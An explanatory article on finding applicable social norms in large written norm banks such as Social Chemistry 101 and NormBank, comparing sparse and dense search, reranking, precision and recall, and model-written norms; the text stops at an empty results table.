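# Finding the social norm that applies to a new situation in a bank of written norms

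## Norm banks and the task of finding a norm for a new situation

A social norm is an unspoken rule, widely shared within a group, about how people ought to behave. No law forbids running a blender at five in the morning, but most people in a block of flats would call it rude. Since about 2020, researchers in language technology have paid people to write such rules down as single sentences, and have published them in collections called norm banks, which run to hundreds of thousands of entries. Norm banks are usually meant for computer programs, such as advice chatbots or household robots, that have to respect conventions their instructions leave out.

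In this literature, a situation is a short description of what somebody does or faces, often a single line. Finding norms for a situation that is not in the bank is difficult because the program must pick out the few that apply from a very large number that do not.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of the task. It tested a software agent in 550 everyday scenes, rendered from a first-person viewpoint, and gave it an ordinary goal in each, such as getting to a destination. The agent could reach the goal properly or improperly, for example by using the crosswalk or by walking straight across the road, and the instruction never mentioned the norm. In one arm of the experiment, the agent received five norms that a search had picked from a bank of 150,000 for a scene that was new to the search.

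A program can read every norm in the bank when the list is short. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) includes tests in which language models received the full list of expected norms and a description of the scene. This is impractical for a large bank, since 260,000 sentences of ten words each come to 2.6 million words for every question. Reading everything would also not be enough. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *NORMCRAFT* that making cultural knowledge available does not determine which norms apply to a given case. In their example, a person asks for advice about sunscreen, and in some places the request also raises expectations about clothing, although the person never mentioned clothes.

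### How people built Social Chemistry 101

Much of the vocabulary of this field comes from Social Chemistry 101, a corpus that Maxwell Forbes and colleagues released in 2020. Its basic unit is the rule of thumb (RoT), a sentence that joins a judgment to an action. In "It's rude to run the blender at 5am", the judgment is "it's rude" and the action is running the blender at 5am. Later resources use both the unit and its name.

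The team first collected about 104,000 one-line situations from four sources. Two were Reddit forums: r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong, and r/confessions, where people admit to things they have done. The others were ROCStories, a research collection of very short stories about daily life, and the archive of Dear Abby, an American newspaper advice column. People usually write to the two forums and to Dear Abby because something has gone wrong, so the corpus probably leans towards conflict, guilt and awkwardness rather than uneventful good manners.

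Paid online workers then read the situations and wrote one to five RoTs for each. The instructions asked for sentences that a reader could understand without seeing the situation, and for distinct ideas, so that workers could not fill the quota by reversing a rule they had already written. Workers also had to balance vagueness against specificity, which affects how easily the rules can be reused. For the blender situation, "It's bad to be inconsiderate" would be too vague, because it fits thousands of situations and helps to settle hardly any of them. A rule that it is rude to run a blender at 5am on a Tuesday in a flat with thin walls would be clear but nearly useless for any other case. The corpus aims for a level between these two, but each worker had to judge where that was, so the RoTs vary in how broadly they apply.

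The result was 292,000 RoTs, or about 2.8 for each situation. Some 260,000 of them have unique wording, but differently worded RoTs can express the same norm. For example, "hitting people is wrong" and "one should not hit others" would count as two unique RoTs.

Workers also labeled the RoTs along twelve dimensions, producing more than 4.5 million labels and short free-text entries. Some labels record whether the rule as a whole is a matter of morality, a social norm, advice or a description of how things are, and which moral foundations it touches (categories of moral concern from psychology, such as care, fairness and loyalty). Workers also guessed, on a five-point scale, how many people would agree with the rule. Other labels record how good or bad the action in the rule is, whether it is legal, and how much cultural pressure people feel to do it or refrain from it. A third group identifies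 which character in the source situation the rule concerns and whether that character actually does the action being judged.

None of the twelve dimensions records the conditions under which a norm holds. If a rule depends on the hour, the place or the person's role, the sentence itself has to state that condition, as the blender rule does with "at 5am". A program can't determine from the labels whether the blender rule covers a café kitchen at the start of the morning shift.

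The corpus is also narrow because its workers wrote in English and its norms are those of English-speaking people in North America. A search for a situation in Hanoi or Lagos will still return a norm, because a ranked search always has a highest-ranked entry, but nothing in the entry will indicate that the norm came from North America.

### What the corpus leaves open

Social Chemistry 101 can be treated as a list of pairs (*s*, *r*), where a worker wrote the RoT *r* in response to situation *s*. To find a rule for a new situation, a program needs a different list, in which (*s*, *r*) means that rule *r* applies to situation *s*.

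A rule that somebody wrote for a situation will normally apply to it, but far more rules apply to a situation than were written for it. The blender rule also applies to a neighbour who wants to start drilling at dawn and to a student who practises the trumpet before breakfast. Workers had no reason to record those links, and with a limit of five rules per situation they could have recorded only a small fraction of them. The absence of a pair from the corpus therefore doesn't show whether the rule applies. The corpus itself links one sentence to several situations only through the roughly 32,000 entries that repeat the wording of another, and only where the repeats come from different situations.

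Retrieval has to supply the missing links, using a proxy for "applies to". The proxy may be similar wording, a trained model's judgment, or agreement between labelled facts, and approaches to the task differ in which one they use. These approaches are also hard to score. If an experimenter treats the recorded pairs as the answer key, a search that returns a suitable rule written for another situation is marked wrong. Apart from a set of human ratings of model-written RoTs, the release included no direct judgments of whether a rule applies to a situation its author never saw.

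### Several norms for one punch

Social Chemistry 101 illustrates its scheme with the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me" and four rules of thumb (RoTs): it is unacceptable to injure a person, people should not steal from others, betraying a friend is bad, and wanting revenge is okay. All four bear on the situation, but they do not all support the same judgment of it. The rules about injury and revenge concern the narrator, while those about theft and betrayal concern the friend.

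Several norms normally apply to the same situation. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) presents a second bank of rules of thumb, with 99,000 distinct ones attached to 38,000 exchanges in which a chatbot replies to a prompt. One difficulty the paper describes is that several competing judgments may apply to a situation at once. The task is therefore to find a small set of norms rather than a single one, and that set can be wrong in two largely unrelated ways.

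The set may contain off-target norms, which a system supplies although they do not apply to the situation. For the punch, a rule about tipping waiters would be off target, and so would "It's rude to punch in late for work", which shares only a verb with the situation.

*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes applicability, which is whether a norm bears on an action, from conformity, which is whether the action follows a norm that bears on it. The two are easy to confuse. The rule against injury applies to the punch, and the punch breaks it. The tipping rule does not apply to the punch, so the punch neither follows nor breaks it.

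Some language models also confuse whether a norm applies with whether it was followed. Singh and colleagues gave seven models 2,615 etiquette stories from 75 countries and asked directly whether the rule shown with each story applied to it. The five small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, wrongly dismissed applicable rules about 38 percentage points more often, on average, when the action in the story was unacceptable than when it was acceptable. The two large commercial models showed no significant gap when they could see the rule. This suggests that using a small model to filter out irrelevant norms after a search is risky, because the norms it discards will tend to be those the person has broken.

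*ZenGen* (2026), a system for reasoning about what the people in a story think and feel, lists several ways that irrelevant norms can do harm. A generic norm can override what a character actually knows or feels, a question about someone's state of mind can turn into a moral judgment, and entries that merely look similar can distract from the question at hand. The paper offers these as reasons for caution and gives no rates for them. Because of these risks, the system skips the lookup when it finds no suitable candidate. This is sensible, since some situations call for no norm, and a search that always returns its five best entries would supply five anyway.

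The opposite failure is to miss a norm that matters. The deciding norm is the one whose removal would change the verdict. Suppose the question is whether the narrator did wrong by throwing the punch. Without the rule against injuring people, a program is left with the rules against theft and betrayal and the rule that a desire for revenge is understandable. It may well excuse the punch, even though all three rules are relevant. The deciding norm also depends on the question. For whether the friend did wrong, the rule against theft may be the deciding norm, and the rule against injury no longer matters.

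### Counting hits and misses

Researchers who study search have standard measures for both failures. A search ranks the entries in the bank and returns the *k* highest, a set that goes by the name top-*k*; in *NormAct*, *k* was five. Precision is the share of returned norms that apply. Recall is the share of applicable norms that the search returned. In symbols, if *R* is the set of returned norms and *A* the set of norms in the bank that apply,

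precision = |*R* ∩ *A*| / |*R*|  and  recall = |*R* ∩ *A*| / |*A*|.

Suppose the bank holds exactly four norms that apply to the punch, the four above. A search ranks the rule about theft first, the rules on betrayal and revenge third and fourth, and the rule against injury eighth. The other six results in the top ten do not apply to the punch.

| Norms returned (*k*) | Of these, norms that apply | Precision | Recall | Rule against injury included? |
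|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% | no |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 75% | no |
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 100% | yes |

A larger *k* never lowers recall, but it usually lowers precision. In the row for five norms, three of the five retrieved norms are relevant, and three of the four relevant norms are retrieved. That would be a decent result in many search applications, but the program still lacks the one norm that settles whether the punch was wrong. Precision and recall give a deciding norm the same weight as any other.

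Recall has another problem, which does not appear in the invented case. Computing recall requires knowing *A*, every norm in the bank that applies, and nobody has that list for a bank of 260,000 sentences. A real bank would also contain dozens of paraphrases of the rule against injury, any one of which would be enough, so a search might have low recall only because it left out repetitions of the same idea.

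Researchers therefore use substitute measures, which need careful interpretation. Zhang and colleagues score a response on "Faithfulness", the fraction of its normative claims that match a reference, which is much like precision. Their "Coverage" is the share of responses that contain at least one matching claim, so it is not recall, although the name suggests it. An answer about the punch that mentions only the theft gets full marks on Coverage.

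### Three views of how to supply the norm

One approach is to search for similar text. The system in *Align on the Fly* (2023) stores more than 950,000 legal and moral rules outside the language model, finds the rules closest in meaning to the question, and gives them to the model with the question. Its builders value that anyone can change the rules without any retraining.

Others propose having a model write the norm. Forbes and colleagues trained models on Social Chemistry 101 to produce rules of thumb (RoTs) for situations outside it. Zhang and colleagues have since gone further by training one model only to infer norms, which a separate, unaltered model then uses.

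A third group argues that a sentence is the wrong thing to match on. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) records the setting, roles and other constraints under which each norm holds. For example, drinking coffee in a café can be expected of a customer but frowned upon for the barista who is serving.

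## The case for looking norms up by similarity of text

People who favour search want to keep the norms outside the language model, in a list of sentences that anyone can open and read. Their main argument is that this gives people more control over the norms, which change over time and differ between places. An editor can correct or delete one sentence in a norm bank, and the next search uses the updated list. A model that has learned norms in training stores them in billions of numerical parameters, where nobody can pick out a single norm and amend it. To change one, a developer has to gather new examples, train the model again, and test whether the change worked and whether anything else changed.

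*Align on the Fly* argues for this approach by rating its own method as easy to update and three common ways of training human preferences into a model as hard to update. The method also works with any language model, including one already trained in those ways, so a team can replace the model and keep the rules. Similarly, Ziems and colleagues built NormBank as a general resource rather than for one task.

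Readers can also trace a stored norm to its source. The legal entries in *Align on the Fly* keep their article numbers, so a person who doubts an answer about preparing a crime can look up Article 22 of the Chinese Criminal Law. Social Chemistry 101 records the situation that prompted each rule of thumb (RoT). How much this tracing helps depends on the bank, however. *Align on the Fly* includes 1,000 social rules that it derived from NormBank by asking GPT-4 to explain why a behaviour was expected or not, then using the explanation as the rule. A reader who traces one of these rules finds GPT-4's explanation before any person's judgment.

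Because the bank is a list, a program can also search part of it. For a legal question, *Align on the Fly* identifies the province or city mentioned and searches only the national laws and the laws of that region, which leaves out laws that could not be relevant.

Searching for a norm before answering each question takes time and computing power, and no search can return a norm that nobody wrote down. When the right rule is in the bank, though, a plain search can do well. On 411 questions about Chinese law, GPT-4 scored 84% alone, 95% with retrieved rules and 98% when the experimenter supplied the correct rule (the oracle norm). GPT-4 had written those questions from the rules, so the wording of question and rule was probably closer than it would be in real life.

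### Scoring norms by shared words

Sparse retrieval scores an entry by the words it shares with the query. The standard formula is BM25 (the letters stand for "best matching"), which search engineers developed in the 1990s. For a situation *q* and a stored norm *d*, it goes through the words *w* of the situation and adds up

score(*q*, *d*) = Σ IDF(*w*) · *f* · (*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁ · (1 − *b* + *b* · |*d*| / *L*))

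Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the norm, |*d*| is the length of the norm in words, and *L* is the average length of a norm in the bank. The engineer sets *k*₁ and *b*, typically to about 1.2 and 0.75. The *k*₁ here is unrelated to the *k* in top-*k*. A word missing from the norm has *f* = 0 and adds nothing to the score.

IDF, or inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is. In a bank of *N* norms, of which *n* contain the word,

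IDF(*w*) = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5))

Suppose that 5 norms in a bank of 260,000 contain "blender" and 20,000 contain "rude". Then "blender" has a weight of 10.8 and "rude" a weight of 2.6, so a match on "blender" counts about four times as much as a match on "rude".

The rest of the formula adjusts for repetition and length. A word that occurs four times in a norm of average length counts only 1.7 times as much as a word that occurs once. In a norm of twice the average length, each match counts for 71% of its weight, because long texts are more likely to share words with a query by chance.

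Neither adjustment does much in a bank of RoTs, which average ten words. A word rarely occurs twice in such a short sentence, and for a norm of average length that contains the word once, the whole fraction equals 1. BM25 then adds up the rarity of the shared words. The length adjustment still penalizes norms that spell out their conditions, because they are longer and so get less credit for each match.

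BM25 needs no training and is easy to inspect, since an editor who wonders why a norm came up can see which words caused it. But a shared word mostly identifies a topic, and some norms on that topic won't apply to the situation. In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) searched their corpus for words beginning with "smok", found 451 rules of thumb (RoTs), and printed nine chosen at random. If a guest lights a cigarette in the host's car, one of the nine fits exactly (it's okay to ask someone not to smoke in your car), and the one about exposing others to second-hand smoke is also relevant. The RoTs about smoking weed or pretending to smoke are not.

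### Scoring norms by the distance between vectors

Dense retrieval compares vectors instead of words. An encoder, which is a neural network trained on a large amount of text, turns each sentence into a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Sentences with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions, even if they have no words in common. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

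cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Many systems scale every vector to length one beforehand, so they only have to compute the numerator. Others use straight-line distance, which gives the same ranking for vectors of length one because ‖*u* − *v*‖² = 2 − 2 cos(*u*, *v*).

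The system encodes the whole bank in advance and stores the vectors in an index. When a new situation arrives, the system encodes only that sentence, compares its vector with those in the index and returns the *k* nearest norms. *Align on the Fly* uses the simplest kind of index, which compares the query with every stored vector. For 950,000 rules and vectors of 1,536 numbers, that takes about 1.5 billion multiplications per query, which a modern computer can do quickly. Larger collections often use an index that groups the vectors into clusters and searches only the nearest clusters. This is faster but can miss a close match in another cluster.

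The bank is easy to edit, since adding a norm takes one run of the encoder and deleting one takes none. Changing the encoder takes much more compute, because vectors from different encoders are not comparable and the whole bank must be encoded again.

What an encoder treats as similar depends on the examples it was trained on. Developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and train the encoder with a contrastive loss, which is a penalty that falls as partners move closer together and strangers move apart. For a batch of *B* pairs (*q*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ), the usual form is

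loss = −(1/*B*) Σᵢ ln [ exp(cos(*q*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(*q*ᵢ, *d*ⱼ) / τ) ]

The fraction is the true partner's share of the total similarity, and τ (the "temperature") sets how sharply the loss separates close scores. For example, in a batch of three pairs with τ = 0.1, a question might have a cosine of 0.8 with its own passage and 0.6 and 0.4 with the other two. Its own passage then gets 87% of the total, and the penalty is 0.14. If the 0.8 and 0.6 were swapped, the share would drop to 12% and the penalty would rise to 2.14. Training adjusts the encoder's parameters, batch after batch, to reduce the penalty.

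Training an encoder of norms on the pairs of situations and RoTs in Social Chemistry 101 can teach it to separate a situation from norms that apply to it, even though the pairs seem ideal for training. The loss treats every other norm in the batch as a wrong answer, but some of those norms may also fit the situation. For example, a batch might contain the early-morning blender and a norm about keeping quiet while others sleep, which a worker wrote for a different situation. Training then pushes the two apart although the norm applies. This will be rare when batches are random. It becomes common if developers add "hard negatives", which are entries that look close to the query but are not its recorded partner. In a norm bank, many of those entries do apply.

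Recent systems have relied on general-purpose encoders. *Align on the Fly* used one from OpenAI, Zhao and colleagues used BGE, and Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-8B. These encoders probably learned similarity mostly from questions paired with answers and other everyday pairs of text, and only incidentally from acts paired with the norms that govern them.

### Matching a situation to earlier situations

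BM25 and an encoder can both compare any two texts, so the designer has to choose what to compare the new situation with. One design finds the most similar situation in the bank and reuses the norms people wrote for it.

Forbes and colleagues built a retriever of this kind as a baseline for their trained models. They set aside a tenth of the situations for testing, and the retriever searched the 80% reserved for training, about 83,000 in all. It measured similarity with BERTScore, which matches each word of one sentence with the word closest in meaning in the other and averages how close the matches are. The retriever then had to choose among the RoTs for the nearest situation. In one version of the test, it received target labels, such as the moral foundation and the share of people likely to agree, and returned the RoT whose labels were closest to them.

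One entry in the corpus is about someone who wants to withdraw a friend's wedding invitation because the friend spoke ill of the marriage. Workers wrote that people who pay for a celebration may invite whom they like, that it is reasonable to take back an invitation from someone who is no longer a friend, and that it is tacky to tell people they can't come once they have been invited. If the new situation is cancelling a colleague's invitation to a birthday dinner after a quarrel, the wedding entry is a good match, and all three rules of thumb carry over. The labels can then be used to choose among them, so a request for a rule about fairness might return the one about who pays.

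The labels helped the retriever, but it would not have them in practice. Forbes and colleagues took them from the annotations that people had made for the test situation itself, and a new situation has no annotations. A program would have to guess the labels or return all the RoTs, which may conflict.

On a relevance scale from 1 to 3, human raters gave this retriever 2.0, RoTs drawn at random about 1.2, and the best trained generator 2.8. The design's weakness is that the nearest situation may involve similar events but different reasons. If the host cancels the colleague's invitation because the colleague has flu, the closest match may well still be the wedding quarrel, whose rule about people who are no longer friends does not fit.

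*EgoNormia* (2025) applies the same idea to video. It tests whether a model can watch a first-person clip and choose the best next action and the reason for it. Its retrieval system stores the correct action for each clip under a written description of the scene. For a new clip, a multimodal model parses the scene, and the system retrieves five stored examples to guide the answer. GPT-4o chose both the right action and the right reason in 39.8% of held-out questions on its own, 41.3% with randomly chosen examples, and 49.2% with the five best matches, so most of the gain came from the similarity of the scenes. However, all the clips come from one collection of videos, and the store probably contained scenes very like those in the test.

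### Matching a situation directly to norms

The other design, used by *Align on the Fly* and by Zhao and colleagues, compares the new situation with the norms themselves. This is sometimes the only option, since statutes and company codes of conduct don't come with a list of the situations that prompted them.

Comparing a situation with a norm is harder because they are different kinds of sentence. A situation reports what a particular person did or faces, often in the first person, and usually contains no judgment, while a norm is general and consists largely of judgment. Social Chemistry 101 deliberately had workers avoid rules tied too closely to one case, so they left out much of the wording that would have helped a search find the norm again.

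An example from the instructions to workers shows that the text most similar to a situation can fail to be a norm that applies to it. The situation is "Telling my husband he shouldn't buy his dream boat". The instructions list as acceptable an RoT that people should be open to discussing big purchases with their spouses, and as unacceptable "Boats are expensive", because it doesn't judge an action. If both were in a bank, BM25 would rank "Boats are expensive" higher, because the acceptable RoT shares no content words with the situation. A dense encoder is more likely to find the acceptable RoT, since it can place "husband" near "spouses" and "buy" near "purchases". But "Boats are expensive" is also close in meaning to the situation.

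The harder comparison can find norms that were written for situations unlike the new one. Another RoT that fits the boat under the guidelines is "It's mean to squash someone's dreams", which also covers a friend who wants to leave a safe job and open a bakery. A search through stored situations would find that rule for the bakery only if it ranked the boat among the nearest matches, which is unlikely because the two situations share few details.

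### A search for the 5am blender

Suppose someone writes "My flatmate runs the blender at 5am while I'm asleep", and the bank contains six norms. The scores in this table are illustrative. The cosine column represents dense search, and the last column shows scores from a reranker, which the next part explains.

| Norm in the bank | Applies? | Cosine | Reranker score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. It's rude to run the blender at 5am. | yes | 0.88 | 0.97 |
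| B. You shouldn't use a blender early in the morning. | yes | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| C. You should clean the blender after using it. | no | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| D. It's considerate to keep quiet when others are asleep. | yes | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| E. It's okay to ask a flatmate to change a habit that bothers you. | yes | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| F. It's polite to offer guests a drink. | no | 0.31 | 0.01 |

With *k* = 3, the dense search returns A, B and C. Two of the three apply, so precision is 2/3 (67%). Four norms in the bank apply, so recall is 2/4 (50%).

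The result is good enough to answer whether the flatmate is being rude, because norm A settles that. It is less useful for answering whether it would be all right to complain, because that depends on norm E, which ranks fifth. A and B take up two of the three places with the same idea, and C was included because it is about blenders.

### Repairs and what they cost

Merging A and B would free a place. In a large bank, paraphrases of a single norm could fill every place. Removing exact copies is easy but leaves the paraphrases in. *NormViz* (2026) has a language model compare a candidate norm with a list of others and decide whether any expresses the same core rule in different words. It does this to keep test norms out of the training data, but the same check could remove paraphrases from a bank.

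The amount of computation needed to remove duplicate norms depends on when it is done. A bank of 260,000 norms contains about 34 billion pairs, far too many for a language model to judge, so an engineer would first have to use an encoder to find likely duplicates. Checking only the top 20 results of a search takes 190 comparisons, but the system has to make them for every query. The check can also delete norms that aren't duplicates. "It's rude to run the blender at 5am" and "It's rude to run the blender at 5am unless you live alone" are nearly the same sentence, but the condition in the longer one may decide a case.

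Merging does not help with norm C. If A and B count as one norm, the top three become A, C and D, and precision is still 67%.

Rewriting the query addresses the difference between the two kinds of sentence. A language model turns the situation into text that resembles a norm, such as "It is rude to make noise while other people are sleeping", and the system searches with that text. Norm D would then probably rank first. This requires one call to a language model per query, which adds delay and a new source of error. If the model writes "People may do as they like in their own kitchen", the search will favour norms about freedom at home. The model's own judgement then determines which norms are retrieved, which undercuts the main argument for having a bank.

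The norm systems in this literature have done less to adapt the query. *Align on the Fly* searches with the question unchanged. Zhao and colleagues built their query from the agent's task, the objects in view and the location. The objects and location add facts that the task leaves out, and the location can match the setting recorded in each NormBank entry, but the query still does not read like a norm. Zhang and colleagues used a language model after the search to turn the three retrieved items into guidance for the case. That can improve how a norm is worded, but it cannot affect which norms the search finds.

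A designer could also rewrite the bank instead of the query, by having a model write a few typical situations for each norm and then matching the new situation against them. The model does this once per norm, in advance, and editors can check the results. Zhang and colleagues had a model write such situations for 610 norms, though they used them to train a norm generator.

Reranking is the repair with the clearest trial on a large norm bank. An encoder turns the situation and the norm into vectors separately, so neither vector can take the other text into account. A reranker takes both texts as one input and scores the pair, so it can detect that norm C is about cleaning while the situation is about noise. With the scores in the table, the top three become A, B and D, which raises precision to 100% and recall to 75%. If the system also merges A and B, it returns A, D and E, which adds the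 norm about asking a flatmate to change.

The drawback is that a reranker can't compute anything in advance. It needs a full run for each pair of query and norm, so a bank of 150,000 norms would require 150,000 runs per query. Engineers therefore use an encoder to pick a shortlist and rerank only that. For each query, Zhao and colleagues retrieved 500 candidates from NormBank by vector similarity, reranked them with an off-the-shelf model and gave the agent the top five. The reranker scored about one entry in 300, so it could not recover a relevant norm that the encoder had ranked below 500th.

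Zhao and colleagues' agent followed the norm in 24.5% of scenes when it was given retrieved norms and in 21.6% without them. They did not separately score the relevance of the retrieved norms, so it is unclear whether the gain was small because the search returned irrelevant norms or because the agent failed to act on relevant ones.

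## The case for having a model write the norm

Reranking, merging paraphrases and rewriting the query help a search choose among existing norms, but they can't help if nobody has written the norm that a situation calls for. People who favour norm generation, in which a language model writes a norm for the situation, expect such gaps to be common because the conditions that matter combine in more ways than workers can write norms for. For example, a bank that covered 5,000 everyday actions, each with six yes-or-no conditions such as whether someone nearby is asleep, would need 64 norms per action to cover every combination. That is 320,000 in all, more than the 260,000 distinct rules of thumb (RoTs) in Social Chemistry 101. A real bank could manage with fewer entries because many combinations would share a verdict, but people also do far more than 5,000 things.

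A stored norm also has a fixed level of detail. Forbes and colleagues gave their workers "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores" as an example of a good RoT. Suppose someone doesn't tip a café cashier who also brings the coffee to the table. That rule may be the nearest one in the bank, but it is about shops, and a search can only return it or leave it out. A generator can write a rule about places where the cashier also serves the table, which is the detail this case depends on.

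The generator also learns from text outside the bank. Developers first train a language model on a large amount of ordinary text, which contains many remarks about what is rude or expected, and then on the bank. When Forbes and colleagues trained one model only on the bank, human raters found its RoTs barely more relevant than RoTs drawn at random. Today's models may know enough to do without the bank. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) states its main finding in its title. But predicting a norm is a different task from writing it out, since a model can correctly predict that people would disapprove and still give the wrong reason.

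### The Neural Norm Transformer

In 2020, Forbes and colleagues trained a group of models on their corpus and named them the Neural Norm Transformer. They started from four language models: OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2, Facebook's BART and Google's T5. All four are now outdated, but the design is still a good guide to how a trained norm generator works.

For a situation *s*, the models should supply an RoT *r*, the action *a* that the RoT judges, and the labels *b*. Some labels, *b*ᵣ, describe the rule, such as its moral foundations and the share of people likely to agree with it. The others, *b*ₐ, describe the action, such as its legality and how good or bad it is. By the ordinary rules of probability,

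*p*(*r*, *a*, *b* | *s*) = *p*(*a*, *b*ₐ | *r*, *b*ᵣ, *s*) · *p*(*r*, *b*ᵣ | *s*)

The last factor is RoT prediction, in which the model predicts a rule and its labels from a situation. Forbes and colleagues named the other factor action transcription, because it produces the action when the rule is already known. They considered this too easy, since a rule such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am" contains its action word for word. They therefore removed the rule from the input and trained on *p*(*a*, *b*ₐ | *s*) instead. In this version, called action prediction, the model must predict from the situation alone which action people would judge.

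If the action model isn't given the rule, the two factors no longer multiply to the full distribution, because a rule and its action depend on each other even when the situation is known. Forbes and colleagues trained separate models for rules and actions, so in the blender example one model could write a rule about noise while the other produced "asking a flatmate to stop". A program that only needs the norm can use the RoT model alone.

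Each RoT model trained on five objectives at once:

- *p*(*r* | *s*): write an RoT from the situation alone.
- *p*(*b*ᵣ | *s*): predict the labels of a suitable RoT.
- *p*(*r* | *s*, *b*ᵣ): write an RoT that fits the situation and a given set of labels.
- *p*(*b*ᵣ | *s*, *r*): label an RoT that is already there.
- *p*(*r*, *b*ᵣ | *s*): choose the labels and write an RoT to match them.

The action models had the same five objectives, with *a* in place of *r*. To combine them, Forbes and colleagues turned every record into one string of text, with the fields in a fixed order and a special marker for each possible label value. Leaving out different fields produced the five versions, which they shuffled together. The model then learned to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, by maximizing

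*p*(*x*) = ∏ᵢ *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Each marker began training with the vector of the ordinary word it stands for, so the marker for a bad action started out close in meaning to "bad".

Users can steer the output with the markers. If the string contains the situation and a marker for fairness, the most probable continuations are rules about fairness, because that marker preceded such rules in training. Forbes and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to call the police on the neighbours, where a norm of reporting crimes conflicts with one of being friends with neighbours. One generator can produce rules on both sides if it receives different markers.

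The steering was uneven. Forbes and colleagues gave the models labels that people had chosen for the test situations, and human raters checked whether the output matched them. The matches were scored from 0 to 1 (F1). GPT-2 XL followed the labels most consistently. Its actions scored 0.51 for matching the label for how good or bad an action is and 0.42 for matching the label for cultural pressure, while entries drawn at random scored 0.27 and 0.21. But for the share of people likely to agree with a rule, GPT-2 XL scored 0.38 and the random entries 0.41, so a user who asked this model for a widely accepted rule could not count on getting one.

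Forbes and colleagues also had GPT-2 XL write RoTs for 50,000 political news headlines, a kind of text not in the corpus. The model wrote more rules about fairness and care for headlines from left-leaning outlets, and more about loyalty and sanctity for those from right-leaning outlets. This agrees with earlier research on the moral concerns of the left and right, though no correlation was larger than 0.05. The test shows that the output varies sensibly across thousands of new inputs, but not that each rule fits its headline.

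### Restricting the model to entries in the bank

A main advantage of a bank is that every norm the program uses is a stored sentence, and free generation gives this up. Strict generative retrieval keeps this advantage because the model, though it still writes token by token, can only write the identifier or exact text of an existing entry. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (2020) describes a system that finds entities, such as Wikipedia pages, by writing their titles in this way.

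A prefix tree is the usual way to limit the model to norms in the bank. Suppose a bank holds three norms: "It's rude to run the blender at 5am", "It's rude to interrupt" and "You should clean the blender after using it". The tree starts with two branches, "It's" and "You". After "It's rude to", it allows only "run" and "interrupt". If the model gives "make" a probability of 0.5, "run" 0.2 and "interrupt" 0.05, the program sets "make" to zero and "run" becomes the best choice. The tree then allows only the rest of that norm. Every finished path ends at a leaf, and each leaf corresponds to one entry in the bank (*From Retrieval to Generation*, 2023).

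To return several entries, the program uses beam search, which keeps only the *k* most probable partial sentences at each step. The computation for a query depends on *k* and the length of an entry, not on the size of the bank. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) reports that simple versions of the tree are too slow on the specialized chips that run large models, and proposes a faster one. It also notes that the tree can be built to leave out valid but undesirable entries, such as outdated ones. A norm bank could use this to exclude norms from other regions.

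Norms would be harder to retrieve this way than titles. A Wikipedia title averages six tokens and usually starts with something distinctive, while an RoT averages ten words and often starts with "It's okay to" or "You should". With a beam of ten, the search could drop the right norm before reaching the word that sets it apart. The tree also has to run to the end of each sentence, so that the model can't stop at a fragment. *Nonparametric Decoding for Generative Retrieval* (2022) builds its tree from the text of the corpus and blocks any token that would leave that text, but this can still allow a fragment such as "It's rude to run the blender", which lacks the condition that makes the stored norm true.

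No published system seems to do this with a corpus of social norms. The closest system is for written law. *Generative Chinese Statute Retrieval* (2026) gives each article of law a structured identifier that includes its legal branch, sub-category and function, such as imposing a punishment or setting out a procedure. The model writes the identifier in response to a question in everyday language. Designers of norm banks could build similar identifiers from labels such as moral foundations, but many norms would share the same labels, so each identifier would also need a unique part.

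| | Generative retrieval | Free generation |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | A stored sentence, with whatever record the bank keeps of its origin | A new sentence with no record |
| Coverage | Norms in the bank | Any norm the model can put into words |
| Invented norms | None, if the tree runs to the end of each entry | Possible |
| Adding a norm | A new path in the tree, and probably more training | More training, or an instruction in the prompt |

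Neither method ensures that the norm applies. The tree guarantees only that the sentence is in the bank, so a model that misreads the situation will return a real norm that doesn't apply to it.

### Rule generators for dialogue

Later generators moved from one-line situations to conversations. For the Moral Integrity Corpus, Ziems and colleagues trained GPT-2, BART and T5 on *p*(*r* | *q*, *a*), where *q* is a person's question and *a* is now a chatbot's reply. The best models wrote RoTs nearly as relevant as human-written ones. In one exchange from the paper, a person asks the chatbot about its latest romantic interest, and it replies, "I discovered how much I love my sister". The generator needs both parts as input because the reply is harmless without the question.

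Most remarks in a conversation call for no norm, and a generator needs a way to recognize them. Canary, a model from *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022), does this by generating a safety label along with any norms. It learns *p*(*l*, *r* | *c*), where *c* is the conversation so far, *l* is the safety label and *r* is the rules of thumb (RoTs). The training text for a problematic remark is the label followed by one or more RoTs, for example a caution label and "It is wrong to call 911 just for fun", while the text for a casual remark is only the label.

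Kim and colleagues trained Canary on their own 58,000 dialogues, in which GPT-3 played a speaker who brings up something harmful or rude and paid workers wrote constructive replies. Before replying, a worker selected one or two RoTs from a list or wrote new ones. For situations from Social Chemistry 101, the list contained RoTs written by people. For situations from ETHICS, another collection of moral scenarios, it contained RoTs generated by a model that Forbes and colleagues had trained. Some of the rules Canary was trained on were therefore written by an earlier model and chosen by a person.

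Canary is a version of T5 that Kim and colleagues first trained on an existing collection of norms or moral judgments and then on the dialogues. They compared its RoTs with the workers' by an overlap score from 0 to 100:

| Model | Overlap (F1) |
|---|---|
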